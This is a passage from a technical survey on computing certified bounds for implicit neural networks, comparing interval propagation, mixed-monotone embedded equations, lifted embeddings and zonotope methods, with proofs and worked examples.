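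Since σ never decreases, we can apply it to each limit directly. Davydov and colleagues prove that the limits are exact for each unit of a single layer, because the chosen endpoints form a point of the input box at which the unit attains its limit. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), the published version of the 2018 paper, describes how to compute the same pre-activation limits with two matrix products instead of four. The centre of the box goes through W as usual, and its radius goes through |W|. Bounding a whole network then takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

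The bounds stop being exact at the second layer. Suppose two units both copy an input x in [1, 2], and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but the box for the two units contains the point (2, 1), which no input produces, so the next layer's bounds are [−1, 1].

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this loss for networks without activation functions. With two layers and input radius ε, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, whereas propagation gives |W₂||W₁|ε. Paths of opposite sign from an input to an output cancel in the product W₂W₁, but propagation adds their absolute values. The two radii agree only if, for each pair of input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. At random initialisation, the ratio of the exact radius to the propagated radius falls polynomially with width and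 exponentially with depth.

### The plain interval equations

An implicit network applies one layer to its own output, so the natural step is to look for limits that the interval calculation reproduces:

z̲ = σ(W⁺z̲ + W⁻z̄ + U⁺x̲ + U⁻x̄ + b),
z̄ = σ(W⁺z̄ + W⁻z̲ + U⁺x̄ + U⁻x̲ + b).

We will call these the plain interval equations. One more interval step with C gives the output limits. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, obtain bounds from a fixed-point equation of this kind. In concurrent work, *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) derived the equations above by unrolling the network into infinitely many identical layers.

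The pair (z̲, z̄) is the hidden state of another implicit network, with 2n units and the weight matrix [W⁺, W⁻; W⁻, W⁺]. The usual solvers can therefore compute the bounds, and implicit differentiation gives their gradients, so a training loss can include the bounds.

A solution is useful only if z̲ ≤ z̄ in every coordinate. Any such solution is sound if the original network has exactly one hidden state for each input. For any x in the input box, the layer maps the box of states between z̲ and z̄ into itself. The layer is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point in that box. This fixed point solves the network equation, so it is the network's only hidden state for x.

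The interval limits also improve on the componentwise sensitivity bound of El Ghaoui and colleagues. Assume that ρ(|W|) < 1, and let m contain, for each unit, the larger distance from its value at the centre of the input box to either of its limits. Since σ never enlarges a difference, m ≤ |W|m + |U|r, where r is the vector of input radii. The componentwise bound follows from this inequality, so the interval box always lies inside the componentwise one. It is often smaller, because σ can bring the limits at each unit closer together.

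The two-unit controller from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Its measurement ranges from −1 to 1, its activation halves negative numbers, and all entries of W are positive, so the lower and upper limits can be computed separately. By symmetry, both units have the same limits. The lower limit solves z = (0.5z − 1)/2, which gives −2/3, and the upper limit solves z = 0.5z + 1, which gives 2. The signal therefore stays within ±0.7 × (2 + 2/3), or about ±1.87. This proves that it respects the actuator's limits of ±2, which the componentwise bound of ±2.8 could not. The condition of Revay and colleagues gives a tighter bound, ±1.56.

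### Where the equations go wrong

In the one-neuron network, z = ReLU(−2z + u) with u in [1, 2], the weight is negative, so each limit depends on the opposite one:

z̲ = ReLU(−2z̄ + 1),  z̄ = ReLU(−2z̲ + 2).

If z̲ = 0, then z̄ = 2, which is consistent because ReLU(−3) = 0. If z̲ is positive, then z̲ = 1 − 2z̄. Substituting gives z̄ = ReLU(4z̄), which holds only for z̄ = 0 and z̲ = 1, so the equations have exactly two solutions.

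| Lower limit | Upper limit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | A sound interval, six times as wide as the exact [1/3, 2/3] |
| 1 | 0 | Not an interval, because the lower limit exceeds the upper |

Even the sound solution gives very little information, since its upper limit of 2 is the value the unit would take with no feedback. This happens because interval arithmetic loses correlations, as it does between two layers. In the network equation, z is the same number on both sides, but interval arithmetic allows the two sides to use different values.

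The iteration need not reach either solution. Starting from z̲ = z̄ = 0, as Li and colleagues do in their unrolled network, it gives (1, 2), then (0, 0), and repeats this cycle forever. These bounds are correct for the layered network, whose state alternates between u and 0, but neither pair contains the implicit network's solution. Starting from the exact bounds (1/3, 2/3), the iteration widens them to (0, 4/3) and then to (0, 2).

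Splitting a loose interval can tighten it. *Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes* (Rasheed and Garg, 2026) develops this idea for logic programming and program analysis, where the best interval from the standard theory may also be very coarse. In the one-neuron network, if z were in [1, 2], the right-hand side would be 0, so this half contains no solution and the bound shrinks to [0, 1]. Splitting more finely brings the bound as close to [1/3, 2/3] as desired. However, with n hidden units, just halving every coordinate once produces 2ⁿ pieces.

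For some networks no ordered solution exists. Consider two units that inhibit themselves and excite each other, both with the same input u in [1, 2]:

W = [−2, 2; 2, −2].

The network satisfies both the monotone condition and the measure condition, and its only hidden state is z₁ = z₂ = u. However, the plain interval equations have no ordered solution. Such a solution would be sound, so its lower limits would be at most 1. Each unit's upper limit, −2z̲ᵢ + 2z̄ⱼ + 2, would then be at least twice the other's, which is impossible for two positive numbers. Iterating the equations from the exact limits of 1 and 2 drops the lower limits to 0, while the upper limits grow to 4, 10, 22 and so on without end.

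### The IBP-MonDEQ layer

Wei and Kolter avoid these failures by restricting the weights. Their IBP-MonDEQ layer is a monotone network with a parameterization of W that they prove guarantees the interval equation exactly one solution. According to Li and colleagues, this parameterization has a hyperparameter m and cannot produce an orthogonal W.

One way to obtain this kind of guarantee for the plain interval equations is to require the monotone condition of the doubled network. Let d and e be the changes in the lower and upper limits. The quadratic form of the doubled weight matrix is then

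½(d + e)ᵀW(d + e) + ½(d − e)ᵀ|W|(d − e),

because W⁺ + W⁻ = W and W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. The doubled network is therefore monotone exactly when W and |W| both satisfy the monotone condition. The requirement on |W|,

I − (|W| + |W|ᵀ)/2 ⪰ mI,

implies the one on W, since vᵀWv can never exceed |v|ᵀ|W||v|. The uniqueness proof for monotone networks then applies to the limits without change. Li and colleagues use a stricter condition, that the largest singular value of |W| is below 1.

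Both conditions imply the Perron-Frobenius condition, ρ(|W|) < 1, under which Davydov and colleagues give a short proof that a fixed point exists. Each row of the doubled matrix contains the same absolute values as a row of W, split between two blocks. With suitable positive weights on the units, all weighted row sums of |W| are below 1, so those of the doubled matrix are too. The interval step is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. If the initial limits enclose the network's initial state, the limits at each step enclose the state at that step, so the final limits enclose the solution.

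(Davydov and colleagues take the unit weights from an eigenvector of |W|. This can have zero entries, for instance in a feedforward network, but the Collatz-Wielandt formula supplies positive weights in every case.)

For ReLU networks, no weaker condition on W gives the same guarantee for all U, b and input boxes. Suppose that ρ(|W|) ≥ 1, and choose a single input for which every unit is on, with hidden state z. Let p be an eigenvector of |W| with non-negative entries and eigenvalue ρ(|W|). As long as all units stay on, the interval step turns the limits z ± tp into z ± ρ(|W|)tp. If ρ(|W|) = 1, all these boxes are solutions. If ρ(|W|) > 1, the limits move apart at every step until they either settle on a second solution or diverge. In the one-neuron network with u = 1, the point 1/3 satisfies the equations, but any error around it doubles until the limits reach a second solution, [0, 1].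 In the network with two self-inhibiting units, the limits diverge.

In an implicit network that satisfies ρ(|W|) < 1, the width of the interval bounds stays finite even at infinite depth. After any number of steps from a single starting state, the limits are no further apart than those of the componentwise bound. By contrast, Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of certified training for deeper convolutional networks to output limits that widen quickly with each layer. Wei and Kolter point out that their fixed point is the result of interval propagation through an infinitely deep network, where such bounds would normally be unstable. The constraint on W keeps them stable, and it would do the same in a finite network that repeats the same layer.

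### What the condition excludes

Davydov and colleagues object that the interval iteration converges only under "strong conditions which limit the expressivity" of the network. As the one-neuron example showed, ρ(|W|) < 1 rules out strong self-inhibition. Winston and Kolter's formula for monotone networks contains the term −AᵀA, which lets training make self-inhibition as strong as needed, and the condition on |W| removes most of this freedom.

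Enforcing the condition can also reduce the rank of W, so that the hidden units respond to fewer independent combinations of their inputs. Li and colleagues found that this happens when W is simply scaled down until the interval equations converge. After each training step, they therefore replace W with an approximation to the nearest orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal, and then scale it down. W may still have to shrink a lot. For example, a 4-by-4 orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/2 has a largest singular value of 1, but its matrix of absolute values has a largest singular value of 2, so W must shrink to less than half its size. For n units, the required reduction can be as large as a factor of √n.

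Wei and Kolter respond to such concerns with experiments in which networks with IBP-MonDEQ layers achieve certified robustness comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size. This is good evidence that the restricted networks are useful, but weaker evidence that the restriction does little harm to performance, because interval training limits feedforward networks too. Mao and colleagues found that such training tightens the bounds but lowers ordinary accuracy. The comparison therefore does not show what an implicit network could achieve if it kept its strong inhibitory loops and had a better bounding method.

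Every feedforward network satisfies ρ(|W|) < 1, so the condition excludes only networks with strongly weighted loops. Loops from a unit to itself are the easiest to handle. The embedded equations in the next section relax the condition to μ(W) < 1 by multiplying each unit's self-weight by the unit's lower bound when computing its lower bound, and by its upper bound when computing its upper bound, instead of using the opposite bound.

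The bounds can also be loose when the condition holds. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) criticises interval propagation for producing certified radii that are too small, because errors accumulate through the layers. The constraint on W keeps the accumulated error finite but does not remove it. In the controller, where ρ(|W|) is only 0.5, the interval bound of 1.87 is still about 53% larger than the exact value of 1.2174.

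## Bounds from an embedded network of twice the size

Plain interval arithmetic gives a poor bound for the one-neuron network z = ReLU(−2z + u) because it lets z take different values on the two sides of the equation. In *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021) correct this for each unit's connection to itself, which changes the interval equations only where that connection has a negative weight. The new equations have a unique and sound solution for every network with μ(W) < 1, and they give exact bounds for the one-neuron network. The idea comes from the theory of mixed monotone systems, which control engineers use to bound the states a physical system can reach.

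### Increasing and decreasing influences

A function is monotone if raising any of its arguments never lowers its value. Its exact range over a box runs from its value with all arguments at their lower limits to its value with all arguments at their upper limits. The function a − b is not monotone, but it increases in a and decreases in b, so it is smallest at the lower limit of a and the upper limit of b.

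A decomposition function makes this separation explicit by taking two copies of every argument. For a map F(z, x), Jafarpour and colleagues require a function d(z, ẑ, x, x̂) that equals F(z, x) when ẑ = z and x̂ = x. It must be nondecreasing in x and nonincreasing in x̂. The same holds for z and ẑ, except that coordinate i of d may depend on coordinate i of z in any way. For example, a − b̂ is a decomposition function for a − b.

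A map that has a decomposition function is mixed monotone. In *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations*, Abate and Coogan (2020) use the decomposition function of a continuous-time system to build an embedding system with twice as many variables, half for the lower limits and half for the upper limits. A single simulation of the embedding system bounds every state that the original system can reach from a given box. Almost every system of practical interest has a decomposition function, and the tight decomposition function gives the narrowest limits. Computing it generally requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, but implicit networks have a simple formula for it.

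### The embedded equations

Split the weight matrix into two parts, W = M + N. The matrix M contains the positive weights between different units and all the weights from units to themselves, whatever their sign. The matrix N contains the negative weights between different units. The embedded network is

z̲ = σ(Mz̲ + Nz̄ + U⁺x̲ + U⁻x̄ + b),
z̄ = σ(Mz̄ + Nz̲ + U⁺x̄ + U⁻x̲ + b),

and its output limits are C⁺z̲ + C⁻z̄ + c and C⁺z̄ + C⁻z̲ + c. The plain interval equations have W⁺ and W⁻ in place of M and N. If no unit inhibits itself, the two pairs of matrices are the same and so are the bounds. The two-unit controller, whose units have self-weights of 0.3, therefore keeps its interval bound of ±1.87.

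In the one-neuron network M is −2 and N is 0, so each limit has an equation of its own:

z̲ = ReLU(−2z̲ + 1),  z̄ = ReLU(−2z̄ + 2).

The solutions are 1/3 and 2/3, the exact range, whereas plain intervals gave [0, 2]. The bounds are also exact for the two self-inhibiting units with W = [−2, 2; 2, −2], for which the plain interval equations had no ordered solution. The connections between these units are positive, so N is again zero. The lower limits solve the original network equation with u = 1 and the upper limits solve it with u = 2, which gives the range [1, 2] for both units.

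### Why a unit's own weight may stay with its own bound

The embedded equations look wrong for a negative self-weight. The largest z minimizes −2z + u, but the equation for the lower limit uses the smallest. For z in [1/3, 2/3] and u in [1, 2], the right-hand side of the network equation ranges from 0 to 4/3, so the layer does not map the box [1/3, 2/3] into itself. The Brouwer argument that justified plain intervals therefore does not apply.

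The justification comes from treating the hidden state as something that moves through time. Jafarpour and colleagues consider the differential equation

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b),

which comes to rest exactly where z solves the network equation. If μ(W) < 1, every path converges to the one resting state. To show that a box contains this state, we only need to show that no path that starts in the box can leave it.

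A path that leaves through the lower limit of unit i must first reach a point where zᵢ = z̲ᵢ. At that point the unit's own value is known exactly, so its self-connection contributes wᵢᵢz̲ᵢ and nothing else. The other units may be anywhere between their limits, so for them we assume the worst case. The rate of change of zᵢ is then at least

−z̲ᵢ + σ(wᵢᵢz̲ᵢ + smallest possible contribution of everything else).

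The embedded equations set this expression to zero, so zᵢ cannot fall below z̲ᵢ. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to the upper limit. In the one-neuron network, the rate at z = 1/3 is −1/3 + ReLU(−2/3 + u), which is zero for u = 1 and positive for any larger u.

The expression is also the tight decomposition function of Abate and Coogan. They define it as the smallest rate of change of zᵢ over the points of the box where zᵢ equals its lower limit. For an implicit network, the minimum lies at a corner, because σ never decreases and its argument is linear. So no other decomposition function of this differential equation can give tighter bounds.

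For ReLU we can reach the same equations without any reference to time. The condition μ(W) < 1 implies that every self-weight is below 1, and a single unit z = ReLU(wz + v) with w < 1 has the solution ReLU(v)/(1 − w). We can therefore solve for each unit's own value first and rewrite the network equation as

zᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢⱼzⱼ + (Ux + b)ᵢ) / (1 − wᵢᵢ).

This network has the same hidden state as the original but no connections from a unit to itself. Its plain interval equations are equivalent to the embedded equations of the original network. Its Perron-Frobenius condition requires positive weights η such that, for every i,

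Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1 − wᵢᵢ,

which is just another way to write μ(W) < 1. The embedded method thus amounts to removing the self-connections exactly and then applying ordinary interval arithmetic to what is left.

Plain intervals are reliable for all U, b and input boxes only under the Perron-Frobenius condition, so for ReLU networks with self-weights below 1, the embedded equations need μ(W) < 1 for some η. The monotone network with W = [0, 2; −2, 0] does not satisfy this. If its two units receive the fixed inputs 1 and 7, the hidden state is (3, 1). Setting both limits to this point solves the embedded equations, but so do the limits [1, 11] for the first unit and [0, 5] for the second, even though the input has no uncertainty. If the iteration starts with a small gap around (3, 1), the gap grows. Jafarpour and colleagues leave the extension to monotone networks, and to the Lipschitz-bounded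 networks of Revay and colleagues, to future work.

### The theorem and its proof

As before, let s be the strongest self-inhibition in the network, and let μ₊ be μ(W) or zero, whichever is larger. The damped iteration for the embedded network is

z̲ ← (1 − α)z̲ + ασ(Mz̲ + Nz̄ + U⁺x̲ + U⁻x̄ + b),
z̄ ← (1 − α)z̄ + ασ(Mz̄ + Nz̲ + U⁺x̄ + U⁻x̲ + b).

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that if μ(W) < 1 for some η, this iteration converges for every positive step size α up to

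1/(1 + s) = 1/(1 − minᵢ min(wᵢᵢ, 0)).

The limit is the same from every starting point, its lower half never exceeds its upper half, and it encloses the hidden state for every x in the input box.

To show convergence, we compute the matrix measure of the embedded network's weight matrix, [M, N; N, M]. Each row contains the same numbers as a row of W, with some moved to the other block and the diagonal entry left in place. If we use each weight ηᵢ for both limits of unit i, the measure therefore equals μ(W). The plain interval equations instead give a doubled matrix that moves a negative self-weight off the diagonal, where the measure counts its absolute value. For the one-neuron network, this changes the measure from −2 to 2.

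Now take two different pairs of limits, and let d be their difference, a vector with 2n coordinates. Write w̃ᵢⱼ for the entries of the doubled matrix. After one damped step, coordinate i of the difference is

(1 − α + αθᵢw̃ᵢᵢ)dᵢ + αθᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ w̃ᵢⱼdⱼ,

where θᵢ is the average slope of σ between the two arguments and lies between 0 and 1. Since w̃ᵢᵢ is at least −s, the coefficient of dᵢ is at least 1 − α(1 + s), and the limit on α keeps this from being negative. We can therefore bound the whole expression by replacing only the off-diagonal weights with their absolute values. In the weighted norm, the new difference is at most

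1 − α + αθᵢμ(W) ≤ 1 − α(1 − μ₊)

times the old one. This factor is below 1, so the step is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. At the largest permitted step, the factor is

1 − (1 − μ₊)/(1 + s),

which is the factor for the original network as well.

The proof that the limits enclose the hidden state runs two iterations side by side. Pick any x in the input box and apply the damped iteration with the same α to the original network, starting from a state z between the initial limits. Suppose that z̲ ≤ z ≤ z̄ after some number of steps. One step later, the lower limit minus the state is, in coordinate i,

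(1 − α + αθᵢwᵢᵢ)(z̲ᵢ − zᵢ) + αθᵢ[ Σⱼ≠ᵢ mᵢⱼ(z̲ⱼ − zⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ nᵢⱼ(z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) + eᵢ ],

where eᵢ is the difference between the smallest possible contribution of the input and its actual contribution. No term in this expression can be positive. In the first term, a coefficient that is not negative multiplies a difference that is not positive. The weights mᵢⱼ are positive or zero and multiply differences of the same kind. The weights nᵢⱼ are negative or zero and multiply differences that are at least zero, and eᵢ is at most zero by definition. The lower limit therefore stays below the state. The same calculation keeps the upper limit above it, and by induction the order holds at every step. Since both iterations converge, it also holds for their limits.

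Both halves of the proof use the restriction on α. Davydov and colleagues point out that damped iteration is the forward Euler method applied to the differential equation, so each step moves along the current rate of change for a short time α. If a strongly self-inhibiting unit overshoots, a discrete step can jump over a limit that a continuous path would have to touch. The restriction on α prevents this by ensuring that raising a unit's current value never lowers its next one.

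For the one-neuron network, s is 2 and the largest step is 1/3. A single step of that size from zero takes the lower limit to 1/3 and the upper limit to 2/3, which is the exact range. Without damping, the limits would cycle forever, as in the plain interval iteration.

The guaranteed factor of 2/3 is pessimistic for this network, but it is exact for the pair of self-inhibiting units, where s is also 2 and μ(W) is 0. When both units have the same value, their self-inhibition cancels their mutual excitation. The lower limits are then 0, 1/3, 5/9, 19/27 and so on, approaching 1, and each step removes a third of the remaining distance.

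### Bounding the class margin directly

Comparing the limits of an output box can fail to certify a classifier's decision even when the box is exact, as in the earlier example with scores 2z and z. Jafarpour and colleagues therefore bound the differences between scores directly.

Let T be the matrix that turns the vector of scores into the differences between the correct score and each of the others. Each row of T contains a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for one other class and zeros elsewhere. The differences are Ty = TCz + Tc, and their lower limits are

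(TC)⁺z̲ + (TC)⁻z̄ + Tc.

If all of these are positive, the network assigns the correct class to every input in the box. We multiply T by C before separating the positive entries from the negative ones. Separating the entries of C first would instead give the comparison of output boxes.

Merging the weights first never gives a worse lower bound on the margin than comparing output boxes. Suppose a hidden unit's value z lies between l and h, and its weights in the correct score and some other score are a and b. After merging, the unit contributes the minimum of (a − b)z over this range. In the comparison of output boxes, it contributes the minimum of az minus the maximum of bz, which may occur at different values of z. For any z in the range, az is at least its minimum and bz is at most its maximum, so (a − b)z is never below the output-box contribution. Summing over the hidden units and adding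 the constants gives the same inequality for the whole margin.

We can also calculate the gain. If a and b have opposite signs, or if one of them is zero, both methods give the same contribution. If they have the same sign, merging raises the lower limit by

min(|a|, |b|) × (h − l).

For the scores 2z and z, the gain is 1 × 1/3, which raises the bound on the margin from 0 to its true minimum of 1/3. The gain is large when the scores of two classes depend on the same hidden units and those units have wide limits.

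The better bound takes little extra time to compute. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, with a network of 100 hidden units, Jafarpour and colleagues needed an average of 9.1 seconds to compare output boxes and 11.3 seconds to bound the margins directly. Bounding the margins directly works just as well with plain interval bounds, because it does not depend on how the limits on z are computed. However, it accounts only for the correlation between scores that share hidden units, and cannot tighten limits on z that are already too wide.

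### Cost and the feedforward case

According to Jafarpour and colleagues, computing the output box takes as much computation as two forward passes of the original network. The embedded network's weight matrix has four times as many entries as W, but each weight of W appears in either M or N, not in both. Computing Mz̲ + Nz̄ therefore takes as many multiplications as computing Wz, and the upper limits take the same number again. Software that does not exploit the zeros in M and N can also use two matrix products, passing the midpoint of the limits through W and their radius through M − N, the counterpart of |W| in interval bound propagation. The guaranteed contraction factor is the same as for the original network, so the number of steps should be similar too.

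In a feedforward network, no unit has a connection to itself, so M is W⁺, N is W⁻, and the embedded equations become the plain interval equations. The units form no loops, so we can solve the equations one layer at a time, starting from the input. Davydov and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the output box from interval bound propagation. The Perron-Frobenius condition holds, which implies the measure condition. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) gives a suitable η, with entries δ for the units of the last layer, δ² for those of the layer before it, and so on, where δ is small enough. Since s is zero, the iteration needs no damping, and without it reaches the solution in as many steps as there are layers.

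The embedded network is thus a genuine extension of interval bound propagation to networks with loops.

### What a box of hidden states still loses

The embedded equations treat a unit's connection to itself exactly, but they ignore correlations between different units. A small change to the one-neuron network shows the effect. Take z = ReLU(−z/2 + u) with u in [1, 2]. Its solution is 2u/3, and the embedded equations give the exact range [2/3, 4/3]. Now route the inhibition through a second unit that copies the first:

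z₁ = ReLU(−z₂/2 + u),  z₂ = ReLU(z₁).

The two networks compute the same function, and the new one also satisfies the measure condition, for instance with η = (0.7, 1). But its inhibitory weight connects different units and belongs to N, so the lower limit of z₁ depends on the upper limit of z₂ and vice versa. At the solution, both units have limits 0 and 2, which makes the bound three times as wide as the exact range.

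If the weight in the indirect loop is −2 instead of −1/2, the measure condition fails for every η. The embedded equations for z₁ then match the plain interval equations for the original one-neuron network and have the same two solutions. The method can therefore handle self-inhibition of any strength only when it is direct. If training produces the same feedback through a chain of units, the bounds widen or become unreliable.

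Abate and Coogan distinguish four sources of looseness in bounds from mixed monotonicity. Two do not arise here, because the decomposition function is already the tight one and the input set is a box. But even the tight function can differ greatly from the true dynamics, as it does in the indirect loop, and the possible hidden states generally do not fill a box, even one whose limits are all exact.

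### Changing the variables or adding new ones

Abate and Coogan address this by computing the box in different coordinates. They replace the state variables with the same number of linear combinations of them, bound the new variables, and translate the result back. A box in the new coordinates is a parallelotope, or slanted box, in the original ones, so it can follow a correlation between two variables. If the transformed system is monotone, this parallelotope is the smallest of its shape that contains the reachable states. One can also compute bounds in several coordinate systems and intersect them. In a two-dimensional example, the intersection of ten such bounds had an area of 1.71, compared with 0.67 for the true set.

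Some networks are not monotone in any coordinates. In the indirect loop with weight −1/2, while both units are on, the rates of change depend on the state through the matrix [−1, −1/2; 1, −1], which has complex eigenvalues of about −1 ± 0.71i. The matrix of a monotone system with two variables has no negative off-diagonal entries, so its eigenvalues are real. A change of coordinates does not change the eigenvalues, so no choice of coordinates makes the loop monotone. A suitable choice may still tighten the bound, but without the guarantee that comes with monotonicity. Jafarpour and colleagues list the design of such transformations for implicit networks as future work.

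Lifted embeddings keep the original variables and add auxiliary ones, each a linear combination of the originals with its own lower and upper limits. Together, the limits describe a polytope, a region with flat faces. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) developed lifted embeddings for continuous-time systems with neural network controllers. The auxiliary variables are useful because they are redundant. For example, if v = z₁ − z₂, then limits on z₁ and v also restrict z₂. A refinement step uses such relations to tighten the limits before the method computes the rate of change at each face.

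We can test the idea on the indirect loop by adding v = z₁ − z₂, which is zero at every solution. Consider the region where z₁ and z₂ are both between 4/9 and 14/9 and v is between −2/3 and 2/3. At the face z₁ = 4/9, the limit on v keeps z₂ at or below 10/9. The rate of change of z₁ is therefore at least

−4/9 − 5/9 + 1 = 0,

and no path can leave there. Without v, z₂ could be as large as 14/9, and the rate could be −2/9. At the face v = −2/3, the rate of change of v is −2v − z₂ + ReLU(−z₂/2 + u). This is smallest for z₂ = 14/9 and u = 1, where it is

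4/3 − 14/9 + 2/9 = 0.

The same argument applies to the remaining faces. No path leaves the region, so the region contains the hidden state for every u in [1, 2]. The bound on z₁ shrinks from [0, 2] to [4/9, 14/9], which removes two thirds of the excess width.

Because only the resting state matters for an implicit network, we can improve the bound further by letting the second unit react faster than the first. This allows narrower limits on v without changing the solutions. As the second unit's speed increases, the bound on z₁ approaches the exact range, [2/3, 4/3].

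In larger systems, it is hard to choose the auxiliary variables and to refine their limits quickly. Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, compare two refinement steps. The first gives the tightest possible limits by solving two linear programs for each variable. The second needs less computation. It collects equations that the variables must satisfy, such as z₁ − z₂ − v = 0, solves each equation for one variable at a time, and applies interval arithmetic to the rest. They choose the equations so that adding an auxiliary variable can never widen the refined limits on the existing variables.

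On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, both versions gave much tighter bounds with more auxiliary variables. With linear programming, the size of the final bound fell from 29.4 with two auxiliary variables to 1.3 with six, which took about 24 seconds to compute. The faster refinement reached 1.7 in 0.03 seconds.

The computation needed for the faster refinement grows with the square of the number of original variables and, in the worst case, with the fourth power of the number of auxiliary ones. Gould and colleagues bounded the positions of a platoon of agents that follow one another past an obstacle. With 12 agents, the system had 48 original and 24 auxiliary variables. They could prove that the agents avoid the obstacle with the refined bounds but not with the unrefined ones, though the refined bounds took 35 seconds to compute instead of 0.03. CORA, a software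 package that uses zonotopes, proved the same in 13 seconds.

Their other test was a chemical reaction. There seems to be no published test of either remedy on an implicit network. The calculation for the indirect loop suggests that lifted embeddings would help, but we knew in advance which difference to add, and the loop has only one pair of units, while a network with 100 hidden units has 4,950. Gould and colleagues suggest learning the auxiliary variables by gradient descent, which their software could support because it can differentiate through the bounds.

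## Bounds from zonotopes, which keep track of correlations

The embedded equations give bounds three times too wide for the two-unit loop z₁ = ReLU(−z₂/2 + u), z₂ = ReLU(z₁), because a box cannot record that the second unit copies the first. A zonotope can record this because it gives each unit a formula instead of a pair of limits, and units that depend on the same unknown quantity share a term in their formulas. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, developed the idea for the variables of numerical programs, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as well established for feedforward networks. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, extended it to monotone networks with a verifier called Craft.

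### One formula per unit

Let a single input x in [1, 2] drive two units, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(x/2 + 1). We write x = 3/2 + e/2, where e is an error term, an unknown number between −1 and 1. Both arguments are positive, so

z₁ = 3/2 + e/2,  z₂ = 7/4 + e/4.

The box for the two units is [1, 2] by [3/2, 2], which bounds the output z₁ − z₂ only to [−1, 1/2]. Subtracting the formulas for z₁ and z₂ gives −1/4 + e/4, so the output lies in [−1/2, 0], which is its exact range.

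In general a zonotope has the form z = a + Ge, where a is its centre, e is a vector of error terms and each column of G contains the effect of one error term on all units. The limits of a unit are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G. An affine map turns the zonotope into another one without any loss:

Wz + b = (Wa + b) + (WG)e.

ReLU is exact too if the argument v of a unit has the same sign throughout the set. If v ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, no single formula reproduces the kink, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replace ReLU(v) by

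λv + μ + μf,  with λ = h/(h − l) and μ = −lh/(2(h − l)),

where f is a new error term for this unit alone. As f varies, the value moves between the parallel lines λv and λ(v − l), and the graph of ReLU over [l, h] lies between them. Any slope λ from 0 to 1 works with a suitable μ. This one gives the smallest area in the plane of v and ReLU(v). For smooth activations such as tanh, Singh and colleagues use the smaller of the slopes at the two ends and draw the lines through the endpoints.

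*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the case v = e, with limits −1 and 1. Here λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so the unit's output becomes 1/4 + e/2 + f/4. Its range is [−1/2, 1], which is looser than the interval bound [0, 1]. The zonotope helps when the network later combines the unit with others that depend on e. For example, the exact range of ReLU(v) − v is [0, 1], for which intervals give [−1, 2] and the zonotope gives [−1/2, 1].

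The computation needed for a ReLU step grows in proportion to the number of error terms, and every unit whose sign is uncertain adds one. This is manageable in a feedforward network. Singh and colleagues tested their verifier, DeepZ, on an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units that had been trained for robustness. It certified 97% of the tested images against pixel changes of up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds per image on average.

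For the two-unit loop, with u = 3/2 + e/2, the zonotope z₁ = z₂ = 1 + e/3 reproduces itself, since

−(1 + e/3)/2 + 3/2 + e/2 = 1 + e/3.

Its limits are [2/3, 4/3], the exact range that the embedded equations did not give. But we found this zonotope because we already knew the answer. A verifier has to find a suitable set without knowing the answer and prove that it contains every solution.

### When a set contains every solution

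Standard program analysis handles a loop by Kleene iteration, which encloses every state the program can be in at the top of the loop. After each pass, it replaces the old and new sets with a set that contains both, called their join, and it stops when the set no longer grows. For an equation solver, this encloses more than is needed, because only the final state matters. For example, if a solver for z = ReLU(−z/2 + u) starts at 0, the joined set must contain 0, although no solution lies below 2/3 when u is in [1, 2]. An analyst can leave the first few passes out of the join if the program cannot stop during them, but must include the later ones.

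Müller and colleagues do not use joins. Suppose that for every x in the input box the solver converges to the network's one solution. Let S and S′ be closed sets of states, where S′ contains the result of one solver step for every x in the input box and every state in S. By their containment theorem, if S′ lies inside S, then S′ contains all the solutions. For any x, a solver started in S lands in S′ after one step. Because S′ lies inside S, every later step also lands in S′. The iterates converge to the solution, which must be in S′ because S′ is closed.

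Müller and colleagues compared Craft with Kleene iteration on a short program that computes square roots by Householder's method. For inputs between 16 and 20, the roots lie in [4, 4.472]. Craft gave bounds of [3.983, 4.493], and Kleene iteration gave [3.738, 4.520]. With inputs up to 25, Craft gave [3.887, 5.104], but Kleene iteration gave no finite upper bound.

In the containment test, the error terms of S must be independent of the input's, because S′ has to cover every combination of an input and a state. A zonotope that shares error terms with the input covers only some of them. In the earlier example, z = ReLU(−z/2 + u), suppose u = 3/2 + e/2 and we start from z = 1 + e/2, using the same e. One step of plain iteration gives 1 + e/4. The new range, [3/4, 5/4], lies inside the old one, [1/2, 3/2], but it misses solutions near both 2/3 and 4/3.

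### Why further steps are safe and useful

This independence makes the first valid set loose. In the same network, let S be [0, 2], written as 1 + f with a fresh error term f. One step maps S onto [0, 2], so the theorem applies, but the bound is no better than the embedded network's bound on the two-unit loop. In later steps, however, the error terms can stay shared. The set already contains every pair of an input and its solution, and a solver step maps each solution to itself, so the set still contains all these pairs after each further step.

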